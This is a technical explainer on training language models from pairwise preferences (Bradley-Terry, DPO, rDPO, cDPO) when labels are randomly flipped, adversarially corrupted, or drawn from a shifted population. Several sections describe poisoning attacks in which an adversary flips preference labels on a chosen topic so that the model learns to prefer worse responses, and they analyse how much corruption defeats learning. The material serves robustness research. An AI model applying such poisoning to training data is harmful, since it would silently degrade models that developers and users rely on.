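# Random label noise, adversarial corruption and distribution shift in preference learning

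## How does a model learn from pairwise preferences, and what does one wrong label do?

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons instead of correct answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes responses like the marked one more probable. Developers of language models adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Language models now learn from the same kind of data, although the judge is often another AI system.

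A model can learn the wrong preferences from comparisons that contain random labelling errors, that someone has tampered with, or that come from a different population than the one the model will serve. All three problems affect the model through the same training process.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label saying which response the annotator preferred. Write W for the response labelled as the winner and L for the other. Most methods then assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward R, and ties the outcome of a comparison to the difference between two rewards:

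P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a reward advantage of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to both rewards changes no probability, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether both responses were good or both were bad.

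The older route from preference pairs to a finished model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. They choose its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(R(W) − R(L)). In the second stage they train the policy, the field's word for the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. The goal is high reward, less a penalty for drifting:

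maximize: average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate.

### DPO and the margin

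Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a little algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary. The maximization above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / S(x)

S(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

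R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log S(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the S(x) terms cancel. What remains, with the policy under training in place of π*, is the margin:

z = β ( log[π(W | x)/π_ref(W | x)] − log[π(L | x)/π_ref(L | x)] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to minimize −log σ(z), averaged over the preference pairs, where σ is the logistic function and z is the margin. The margin measures how strongly the current model favours the response labelled the winner, and it is negative when the model favours the other response.

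Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of W from −50 to −42 and lowered that of L from −49 to −61. The shifts are +8 and −12, so z = 0.1 × (8 − (−12)) = 2. The model's probability that W wins is σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses shift relative to each other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice both can fall during training, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. He also reports that DPO and similar methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers still use them widely because they are much simpler to run.

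The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters θ change, explains how much each pair contributes:

gradient = −σ(−z) · β · ( ∇log π(W | x) − ∇log π(L | x) )

A training step goes against the gradient, so it makes W more probable relative to L. The factor σ(−z) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the model already ranks the pair as labelled and close to 1 when the model firmly ranks it the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the language model to degenerate. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from one the model has ranked wrongly, so it gives both a large weight.

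### The log-linear policy

Most theorems about faulty preference data concern a simplified policy, called log-linear. Each pair of prompt x and response y has a fixed list of numerical features φ(x, y), and the policy gives the response a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(x, y)), where θ·φ is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters θ. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) suggests picturing φ as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and θ as the weights of that layer.

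The simplification pays off at once. Let v = φ(x, W) − φ(x, L) be the feature difference, and let b be the reference policy's log-probability of W minus its log-probability of L. The normalizing sums cancel again, and the margin becomes

z = β (θ·v − b)

This function is linear in θ, so DPO becomes a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that two-stage RLHF with a linear reward reduces to the same regression problem.

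For the linear reward, a bound on the parameter error also bounds the lost reward. If the estimated parameters are at distance d from the true ones and every feature vector has length at most 1, the estimated reward of any response is off by at most d. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward then falls short of the best policy by at most 2d on average, because the estimate can be up to d too high for the chosen response and up to d too low for the best one.

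This setting is simpler than ordinary training, which changes all the layers, so the features move while the parameters are being fitted and the loss is generally no longer convex. The theorems also tend to assume that the best policy belongs to the log-linear class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which it does not. Three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. For every θ above zero, the average reward is lower than at the start.

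That policy is log-linear, and the example has unlimited clean labels. The failure comes from combining a policy class too narrow for the true rewards with an unbalanced choice of pairs. A model's poor performance is therefore weak evidence of bad labels, and a theorem that assumes the class contains the best policy does not cover this failure.

### One wrong label

Suppose the annotator preferred W and the dataset records L. Swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of the margin and changes nothing else. Write the loss as ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Then

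ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log( e^z (1 + e^(−z)) ) = z + ℓ(z)

The swap changes the loss by exactly z.

| Margin z under the correct label | Loss, correct label | Loss, swapped label | Gradient weight, correct label | Gradient weight, swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

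Swapping the label on a pair doesn't change the loss if the model gives both responses equal probability. If the model strongly favors the correct response, the swap raises the loss, and the increase has no upper limit. If the model favors the wrong response, the swap lowers the loss.

The effect on training follows by taking the gradient of the same identity:

∇ℓ(−z) − ∇ℓ(z) = ∇z

For the log-linear policy, z = β(θ·v − b), so the right-hand side is βv, which does not depend on θ. A flipped label therefore adds the same vector to the gradient at every step of training, whatever the value of θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) first stated this result for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

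This is consistent with the table, where the weight on a swapped label climbs from 0.50 to 0.98 as the margin grows. The correct label contributes −σ(−z)βv to the gradient and the swapped one contributes +σ(z)βv. The weights σ(−z) and σ(z) always add up to one, so as the margin grows, the swapped label's weight rises by exactly as much as the correct label's falls.

The length of the shift is β times the length of v, so it measures how different the two responses are in the feature space. If the features have length at most 1, the shift cannot exceed 2β. Flipping the label on a pair of near-identical responses does almost nothing, and anyone with the features can compute the size of the effect before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports that 35,256 of 160,000 training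 pairs from the public Stanford Human Preferences data had a shift of zero. A wrong label on any of these pairs, which make up more than a fifth of the data, would have had no effect on the paper's log-linear model. The count depends on the features, and a richer set might separate responses that this one could not.

If the total loss over all pairs curves upward at a rate of at least m in every direction, flipping one correct label moves the finished model's parameters by at most β‖v‖/m, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This bound holds because the gradient at the minimum for the correct labels is zero before the flip and βv after it. Each additional pair can add curvature, so m tends to be larger for a large and varied dataset, where one wrong label has little effect. The gradient changes from several wrong labels add as vectors, so their combined effect depends on which pairs are mislabeled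 as well as how many.

Outside the log-linear case some of this survives. A linear reward model has the same constant shift, v without the factor β, though what it does to the final policy also depends on the second stage of training. For a neural policy the identity still holds exactly, with

∇z = β ( ∇log π(W | x) − ∇log π(L | x) )

but this vector generally changes as θ changes. A calculation made before training is then only a snapshot, and without convexity the bound on how far the minimum moves is lost too.

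### An upset is not an error

A wrong label, in the sense used so far, is an error that reverses the label the annotator would otherwise have given. A label can also favour the weaker response when no error has occurred. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the Bradley-Terry label as a random draw. If one response has a reward advantage of 1.39, it wins with probability 0.8, so one label in five favours the weaker response even if every annotator is careful and every record is accurate. Such a label is an upset, as when the lower-rated player wins a game of chess.

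DPO learns the right margin only if the data include upsets, the comparisons that the weaker response wins. If the stronger response wins with probability 0.8, the expected loss on the pair is 0.8 ℓ(z) + 0.2 ℓ(−z), which equals ℓ(z) + 0.2z by the identity above. This is smallest where σ(z) = 0.8, which gives a margin of 1.39. Without the upsets, the term 0.2z disappears and the loss keeps falling as z grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the weaker response never wins.

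Christiano and colleagues modelled rater errors separately from the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people keep making mistakes however obvious the comparison is. Half of those random answers reverse the label, so the flip rate is 5%. At a reward gap of 10, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the rater will prefer the lower-reward option about once in 22,000 comparisons, while random answers still reverse one label in twenty.

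Chowdhury and colleagues separate genuine upsets, where the weaker response is truly preferred, from labelling errors in the same way. They first draw a true preference, then flip it with some probability. In 1,000 comparisons where the stronger response has a win probability of 0.8, on average 800 labels favour the stronger response and 200 favour the weaker one before any flips. A 10% flip rate would then reverse about 80 of the 800 and 20 of the 200. That leaves 260 labels for the weaker response, of which 180 are genuine upsets and 80 are errors. The other 20 errors are among the 740 labels for the stronger response.

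## How do random noise, adversarial corruption and distribution shift differ?

Suppose careful annotators compare pairs of responses, and in every pair the better response wins 80% of the time. The worse response wins the other 20%, and those labels are not errors. A model trained on this dataset can go wrong in three ways.

In case (a), each label flips with probability 0.2. Out of 100 comparisons, the better response keeps 64 of its 80 wins and gains 4 of the 20 that it lost, so the data show a win rate of 68% on every topic.

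In case (b), an adversary controls 20% of the labels and reverses every label on one topic, which makes up 20% of the data. The better response then wins 20% of comparisons on that topic and 80% elsewhere.

In case (c), nobody alters the data. But half of the model's future users prefer that response only 30% of the time, so its average win rate among all future users is 55%.

| Case | Win rate in the data | Win rate to aim for |
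|---|---|---|
| (a) Random flips | 68% on every topic | 80% |
| (b) Adversary | 20% on one topic, 80% elsewhere | 80% on every topic |
| (c) Shift | 80% | 55%, averaged over future users |

Cases (a) and (b) have the same average over the whole dataset, 68%, so a developer who checks only that figure can't tell them apart. But a model trained on (a) still ranks every pair correctly, while a model trained on (b) learns to prefer the worse response on one topic. An audit of the labels in (c) would find no errors, because the labels are right.

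### Flips that happen by chance

Under symmetric noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η, which lies below 1/2. If a response would win with probability p in the absence of errors, its win rate in the data is

p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), which is the same as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

The second form shows that flips shrink every lead over 50% by the same factor (0.6 when η = 0.2) and never turn a winner into a loser. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that random noise likewise changes each candidate classifier's apparent error rate but not the expected ranking of the candidates. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction of DPO, called rDPO, depends on their assumption that preference data has this kind of noise.

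Real annotators seldom make errors at a uniform rate, but privacy software flips labels on purpose at a fixed rate, so that nobody can be sure what an individual annotator chose. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) study such labels in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. The developer can look up the flip rate because it is a setting in the software.

Instance-dependent noise gives each pair i its own flip rate ηᵢ, which may depend on the prompt, the responses or the annotator. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) replace η with ηᵢ in the formula above. They consider a fixed rate unrealistic, partly because long or hard-to-read responses put more strain on annotators. Errors can also depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates flips that cluster on pairs with a high value of such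 a feature.

Massart noise is a special case in which ηᵢ varies but never exceeds a bound below 1/2. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) formally defines it. When all the rates are equal, Massart noise reduces to symmetric noise. The bound ensures that a response that would win most comparisons without errors still wins most of them in the data, but it does not preserve the ranking of pairs by win rate. If labels flip at a rate of 0.4 on a pair with a true win rate of 80%, the observed win rate is 56%, which is less than the 60% of a closer pair with no flips. A model trained on these labels would learn that the second pair has the larger gap in quality. A flip rate above 1/2 also changes the winner. At a rate of 0.7, a true win rate of 80% appears as 38%. The model of Xu, Ye and colleagues allows such rates, so it is broader than Massart noise.

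Uneven flips can make learning much harder even if they are rare. Suppose that 1% of the labels each have a 30% chance of being flipped and the rest are correct. A perfect classifier would disagree with only 0.3% of the labels. Yet *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) finds that, for linear classifiers, probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below the flip rate, here 30%.

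These classification results assume that every input has one true label. Preference data also contain upsets, and how to treat them depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to know which response is better can count upsets as noise too. But in near-ties, upsets happen almost half the time, which violates the Massart bound. A weaker condition, Tsybakov noise, allows rates close to 1/2 as long as such inputs are rare. Someone who wants to learn the rewards must keep the upsets and correct only for the errors, so a theorem about classifiers does not automatically apply.

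### Changes that an adversary chooses

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who chooses the altered points. Under noise, the points are chosen at random, even if an adversary then decides what to do with each one. In a poisoning attack, the adversary also chooses the points, within a budget.

The difference is large in case (b). If 20% of the labels were picked at random and the adversary could then set them at will, the win rate on the targeted topic could fall no lower than 64%, because four fifths of the labels there would be unchanged. An adversary who picks which labels to change can reduce the win rate to zero by changing only 16% of the dataset, since upsets already account for a fifth of the topic's labels.

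Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, describes an adversary who acts without seeing the data. Each data point comes independently from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P is the true distribution, Q is any distribution the adversary likes, and α is the corrupted fraction. The adversary can add bad points but cannot remove good ones.

Strong contamination removes both limits. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it using an adversary who inspects all n clean points after they are drawn, then replaces up to αn of them with arbitrary points.

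Suppose a Huber adversary with α = 0.2 adds only pairs on the targeted topic in which the better response loses. Out of 100 pairs, 20 are then fake and 16 are honest pairs on that topic, of which the better response wins 12.8 on average. Its win rate on the topic drops to 12.8/36, or 36%, and the topic's share of the data grows from 20% to 36%. The strong adversary lowers the win rate to zero without changing the topic's share.

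*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's adversary, who adds points without seeing the sample, is equivalent to one who sees the sample first. The same tasks are possible against both, but the amount of data needed can still differ. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp separations in this amount between adversaries who see the sample and adversaries who do not. Being able to delete good points is a separate advantage that the equivalence does not remove.

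Papers on preference learning use the names of contamination models inconsistently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses "Huber contamination" for an attacker that inspects the dataset and alters up to a fixed fraction of it. This is strong contamination, as the same five researchers call it in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026). Weng and colleagues use "Huber" in its original sense and apply it to labels only. A guarantee against strong contamination also covers Huber contamination at the same α, apart from chance variation in the number of bad points, but the reverse does not hold.

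### Labels only, or responses too

An adversary who can alter prompts and responses as well as labels is more dangerous, because it can create many false examples of a rare kind of comparison. Diochnos describes a classic proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Suppose a classifier's error must be below 10%, and two candidate rules disagree only on one rare input, which makes up 10% of the data. The learner must then classify that input correctly.

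Now suppose the adversary has a 1 in 11 chance of controlling each example, and always submits the rare input with the wrong label. These false examples make up 1/11 of the dataset. Genuine examples of the rare input make up 10% of the other 10/11, which is also 1/11. Both labels therefore appear equally often on the rare input. The data look the same whichever rule is true, so no algorithm can tell which one is, however large the sample. In general, no algorithm can achieve a target error of t once the adversary controls a share t/(1 + t) of the examples.

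Diochnos shows that learning can succeed at any corruption rate below 1/2 if the adversary can change only labels and chance picks which ones, because honest labels remain the majority on every input. In preference data that majority is smaller, since the better response sometimes loses honest comparisons. If the adversary controls 20% of the labels, a response that wins 60% of honest comparisons can fall to 48%.

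A similar contrast appears in regression, where a numerical outcome takes the place of the label. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome the response. When contamination affects both inputs and responses, part of the error never goes away. When the inputs are clean, the error can shrink to zero, because inputs with very large values provide more information than the contamination can obscure. The gain is mostly theoretical. With 10% contamination and a million observations for every parameter, the paper's formula cuts the contamination term only to about a third. The paper also gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve even this reduction. If the adversary can choose which responses to alter, instead of having them chosen at random, the permanent error returns.

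### Accurate data from the wrong population

Under distribution shift, the training distribution P is accurate, but the model will face a different distribution Q. The prompts may change, or the responses, or the preferences themselves. Developers don't know Q in advance, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for a whole collection of candidates, the ambiguity set:

U = { Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r }

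D is a measure of distance between distributions and r is the radius. Training then minimizes the loss on whichever member of the set is worst for the model:

minimize over θ: the maximum over Q in U of the average loss under Q

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) applies this to DPO with two choices of D. With the KL divergence, the ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the training distribution P, so a kind of comparison that never occurs in P cannot occur in Q. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so its ambiguity set can include distributions with new data points.

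An ambiguity set includes the users who actually arrive only if its radius is large enough. In case (c), the win rate falls from 80% to 55%, a KL divergence of about 0.16. If only the preferences change, and by the same amount in every pair, a set of radius 0.05 includes win rates only down to about 67%, so it excludes these users. One cannot tell from the training data which radius is large enough.

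### Undoing a past change or preparing for a future one

Robust statistics, the field that studies contamination, and DRO both use the ideas of an adversary and nearby distributions. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that the two nevertheless rest on opposite philosophies, because contamination happens before training and shift happens after it. Contaminated data are a damaged record of the true distribution, which is the one the model will work in. Under shift, the data accurately record a distribution that the model will not face.

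They describe each situation as a game against nature. With contamination, nature moves first. The statistician sees the damaged data, can try to repair them, and chooses a model afterwards. With shift, the statistician has to commit to a model first, and nature then picks the environment. The two orders of play suggest two objectives:

robust statistics: minimize over θ the **minimum** over Q in V of the average loss under Q

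DRO: minimize over θ the **maximum** over Q in U of the average loss under Q

V is the set of distributions the data might have had before contamination. The min-min objective is optimistic because it selects the distribution in V that some model fits best, whereas the min-max objective is pessimistic.

Suppose the recorded win rate is 68%, and both V and U contain every win rate from 56% to 80%. The lowest achievable DPO loss falls as the win rate moves away from 50%, so the optimist chooses 80%, a margin of 1.39, and the pessimist chooses 56%, a margin of 0.24. The optimist is right if random flips have lowered the rate from 80%, as in case (a), but if the 68% is accurate and future users will be more divided, the pessimist's margin will suit them better.

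But we can't tell from the 68% alone that the contamination lowered the rate. An adversary could just as well have raised it from 56%, in which case the optimist's correction would make the error worse. Min-min methods therefore need additional assumptions about what clean data look like. Blanchet and colleagues report that if V contains only suitably well-behaved distributions, a min-min estimate of a mean achieves the best possible dependence on the corrupted fraction. They also note that min-min problems are typically non-convex, which makes them harder to solve.

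The two attitudes lead to opposite treatment of the same pair. Suppose a model gives a pair a margin of −4, and so a high loss. Mandal and colleagues use a min-min method that fits the reward while discarding the fraction α of pairs that fit worst, so it would probably discard this one. A DRO method with a KL ambiguity set gives the pair extra weight, because future users might produce more like it. The choice between them depends on whether the label is wrong or merely unusual, although Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna have since connected the two traditions.

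### When more data help

| Threat | Who chooses the change | When it happens | What the method should recover | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Chance, at one rate | Before training | Preferences before the flips | Error shrinks to zero if the flip rate is known |
| Instance-dependent noise | Chance, at a rate that varies | Before training | Preferences before the flips | Error shrinks to zero only with good estimates of the varying rates |
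| Huber contamination | An adversary who adds points without seeing the data | Before training | The clean distribution | An error floor remains |
| Strong contamination | An adversary who inspects the data and replaces points | Before training | The clean distribution | An error floor remains, at least as high |
| Distribution shift | Changing circumstances; DRO assumes the worst case in its set | After training | Good performance on a future distribution | A better picture of the old population only |

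Suppose again that the recorded win rate is 68%, but now with unlimited labels for a single comparison. If symmetric noise with η = 0.2 produced this rate, inverting the formula for p′ gives a true win rate of exactly 80%. With finite data, estimating the true rate to a given precision takes nearly four times as many labels as it would without flips, but enough labels can achieve any desired precision.

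If the cause is Huber contamination with α = 0.2, the true rate could be anything from 60% to 85%. It is 60% if every bad label favours the better response (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%) and 85% if every bad label favours the worse one (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 0% = 68%). Both cases produce the same distribution of labels, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same construction to prove that no method can estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution with an error below a constant times α. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also remove honest labels, and the range widens to 48–88%. This range includes 50%, so the data are not enough to determine which response is better.

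Weng and colleagues obtain both effects in one bound. For labels that an adversary corrupts in Huber's sense and that then flip at random, the reward lost by their method is at most a constant times

K · ( c · √(log N / n) + α ), with c = 1/(1 − 2η)

Here n is the number of pairs, N is roughly the number of candidate policies, and K grows as coverage gets worse. Coverage is how well the data represents the responses a good policy would give. Random flips multiply an error term that disappears as n grows. The corrupted fraction adds a separate error that remains however large n is, and poor coverage increases that error.

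For distribution shift, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that with log-linear policies, their estimate approaches the ideal parameters for the chosen ambiguity set at a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving the error bound takes sixteen times as much data. Those parameters are ideal for the worst distribution in the set, which may not resemble the actual users. In case (c), another million comparisons from the original annotators would make the 80% estimate more precise but provide no information about the users whose rate is 30%.

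## How are labels flipped at random corrected, and what is guaranteed?

Symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability η, turns a true win rate p into p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). This multiplies every lead over 50% by 1 − 2η. Anyone who knows η can invert the formula to recover p. Two of the three main corrections do this, while the third, a popular form of label smoothing, applies the formula a second time.

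### What plain DPO learns from flipped labels

Given enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO fits the win rate in the data. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the resulting margin as log(p′/(1 − p′)), where clean labels would give log(p/(1 − p)). With η = 0.2, strong preferences lose the most:

| True win rate | Win rate in the data | Margin from clean labels | Margin from flipped labels |
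|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Even a response that would always win under correct labels wins only 80% of the time in these data, so the learned margin cannot exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 here. A log-linear policy generally can't reproduce such unevenly shrunken margins. Plain DPO then fits them as closely as the policy allows, and more data do not remove the discrepancy.

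The finished policy stays too close to the reference policy, as if the developer had set β too high. How much this matters depends on β, because training multiplies the odds of W against L by e^(z/β). For the 80% pair, the odds rise by a factor of 2.1 instead of 4 when β = 1, and by a factor of about 1,900 instead of a million when β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy will hardly ever choose L over W with either factor. This may be one reason Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO tolerates noise in some settings.

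### Three ways to use a known flip rate

The most direct correction adds the flips to the model. If σ(z) is the probability that the annotator truly prefers W, the probability that the dataset records W as the winner is (1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z). Maximum likelihood then means minimizing

noisy-label loss = −log[ (1 − η)σ(z) + ησ(−z) ]

The average loss is lowest when the predicted rate for recorded labels matches the rate in the data, which happens when σ(z) = p. In case (a), where a true rate of 80% appears as 68%, the estimate is 80%.

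Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It averages the two losses instead of the two probabilities:

cDPO loss = (1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ηz

The second form follows from the identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the noisy-label loss by Jensen's inequality, because −log is convex and so its average value is at least its value at the average. But the two losses have their minima at different points.

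Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), starts from a requirement. They want a loss ℓ̂ whose average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label, whichever response the annotator preferred:

(1 − η)ℓ̂(z) + ηℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − η)ℓ̂(−z) + ηℓ̂(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtracting, leaves (1 − 2η)ℓ̂(z) on the left. Hence

rDPO loss = [ (1 − η)ℓ(z) − ηℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(z) − [η/(1 − 2η)] z

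cDPO adds a multiple of the margin z to the DPO loss, and rDPO subtracts one. Flipping a label raises the DPO loss by z, so flips at rate η raise it by ηz on average. rDPO cancels this average increase. It has to subtract more than ηz from each pair's loss because the subtracted term changes sign on flipped labels. cDPO instead adds ηz to each pair's loss, on top of the increase from the flips.

Zhou and colleagues rewrite the rDPO loss as a shift and rescaling of the labels, which makes the methods easy to compare. Plain DPO counts a recorded win as 1 and a recorded loss as 0, and fits the average. With η = 0.2:

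| Method | Value of a recorded win | Value of a recorded loss | Estimate in case (a) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 68% | 0.75 |
| cDPO | 0.8 | 0.2 | 61% | 0.44 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | −0.33 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | No fixed value | No fixed value | 80% | 1.39 |

For example, the rDPO estimate is 0.68 × 1.33 − 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.80. The random flips lower 80% to 68%, and cDPO has the effect of a second round of flips, which lowers it to 61%.

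cDPO still has a use. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and the plain DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that can memorize the data becomes overconfident. The cDPO loss on a single pair has its minimum at σ(z) = 1 − η and stops this growth. rDPO makes the problem worse, because its loss on a single pair falls towards minus infinity. The theorems about rDPO avoid this by restricting the parameters to a bounded set. A developer who trains a large network has to restrain it in some other way, for instance by stopping early.

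rDPO and cDPO are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) attributes rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but prints the cDPO formula, with a plus sign and no division by 1 − 2η. In TRL, a widely used training library, users enter the rDPO flip rate as "label_smoothing", as Zhou and colleagues describe, although rDPO does the opposite of smoothing.

### How each loss treats a pair that the model contradicts

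Plain DPO gives each pair the gradient weight σ(−z). Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO lowers this weight by η at every margin, while rDPO raises it by η/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.2 the weights are:

| Margin z | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noisy-label likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
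| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At margins above 1.39 the cDPO weight is negative, so training shrinks the margin. The rDPO weight never falls below 0.33, even on pairs where the model already gives the labelled ranking a probability near 1. rDPO also moves the model further in the wrong direction when a label is wrong. It relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so that the larger steps in the right direction outweigh those in the wrong direction on average.

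The two methods that estimate 80% differ most at a margin of −4, where rDPO gives the label its largest weight and the noisy-label likelihood gives it almost none. Under the noise model, a flip explains such a label much better than an upset does, and the noisy-label loss can't rise above −log η, which is 1.61. But a loss with a ceiling cannot be convex, so training may stop at a point that is only locally best. The rDPO loss stays convex for a log-linear policy because it only adds a linear term to the DPO loss.

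None of the three methods identifies the flipped labels. In case (a), 32 of every 100 labels favour the weaker response: 16 flips and 16 genuine upsets. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that a single label is not enough to determine whether it was flipped. If we knew the true margin z exactly and considered a flip and a correct record equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess would still be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|), which is 20% for a margin of 1.39.

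### How much more data the correction takes

Removing the bias makes the estimate more variable. Reversing a label changes the plain DPO loss by z and the rDPO loss by cz, where c = 1/(1 − 2η). The factor c is 1.67 at η = 0.2 and 5 at η = 0.4.

The same factor appears in the guarantee. For a log-linear policy with d parameters, and data whose feature differences vary in every direction, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the lost reward by a constant times

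c · √(d/n)

The error shrinks to zero as the number of pairs n grows, but reaching a given bound takes c² times as many pairs as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. These multiples apply to the bound, and the increase for a particular comparison can differ. In case (a) it is nearly fourfold, more than the bound's 2.8, because labels that split 68 to 32 also vary more than labels that split 80 to 20.

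If the data barely vary in some direction, the original bound contains a second term, which does not depend on η and shrinks only as n^(−1/4). It arises where the proof compares the spread of the features in the sample with their spread in the whole population. To make the comparison valid, the proof adds a small constant to the spread in every direction. Chowdhury and colleagues used a constant of order √(d/n), whose square root enters the bound and gives the slow rate. Zhou and colleagues kept the rDPO algorithm but showed in a new analysis that a constant of order d/n is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the whole bound shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound then takes about 4 times as much data instead of 16.

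Other constants in these bounds can matter more than the noise. One grows exponentially with the largest possible margin, because the logistic curve is nearly flat where one response almost always wins, so even a large error in the reward hardly changes the labels there. If margins can reach 5, this factor is about 150, with or without flips. Another constant measures how well the data cover the policies. Zhou and colleagues point out that the DPO bound requires data that cover every policy in the class. RLHF needs data that cover only the policy it is compared with, if it pessimistically judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

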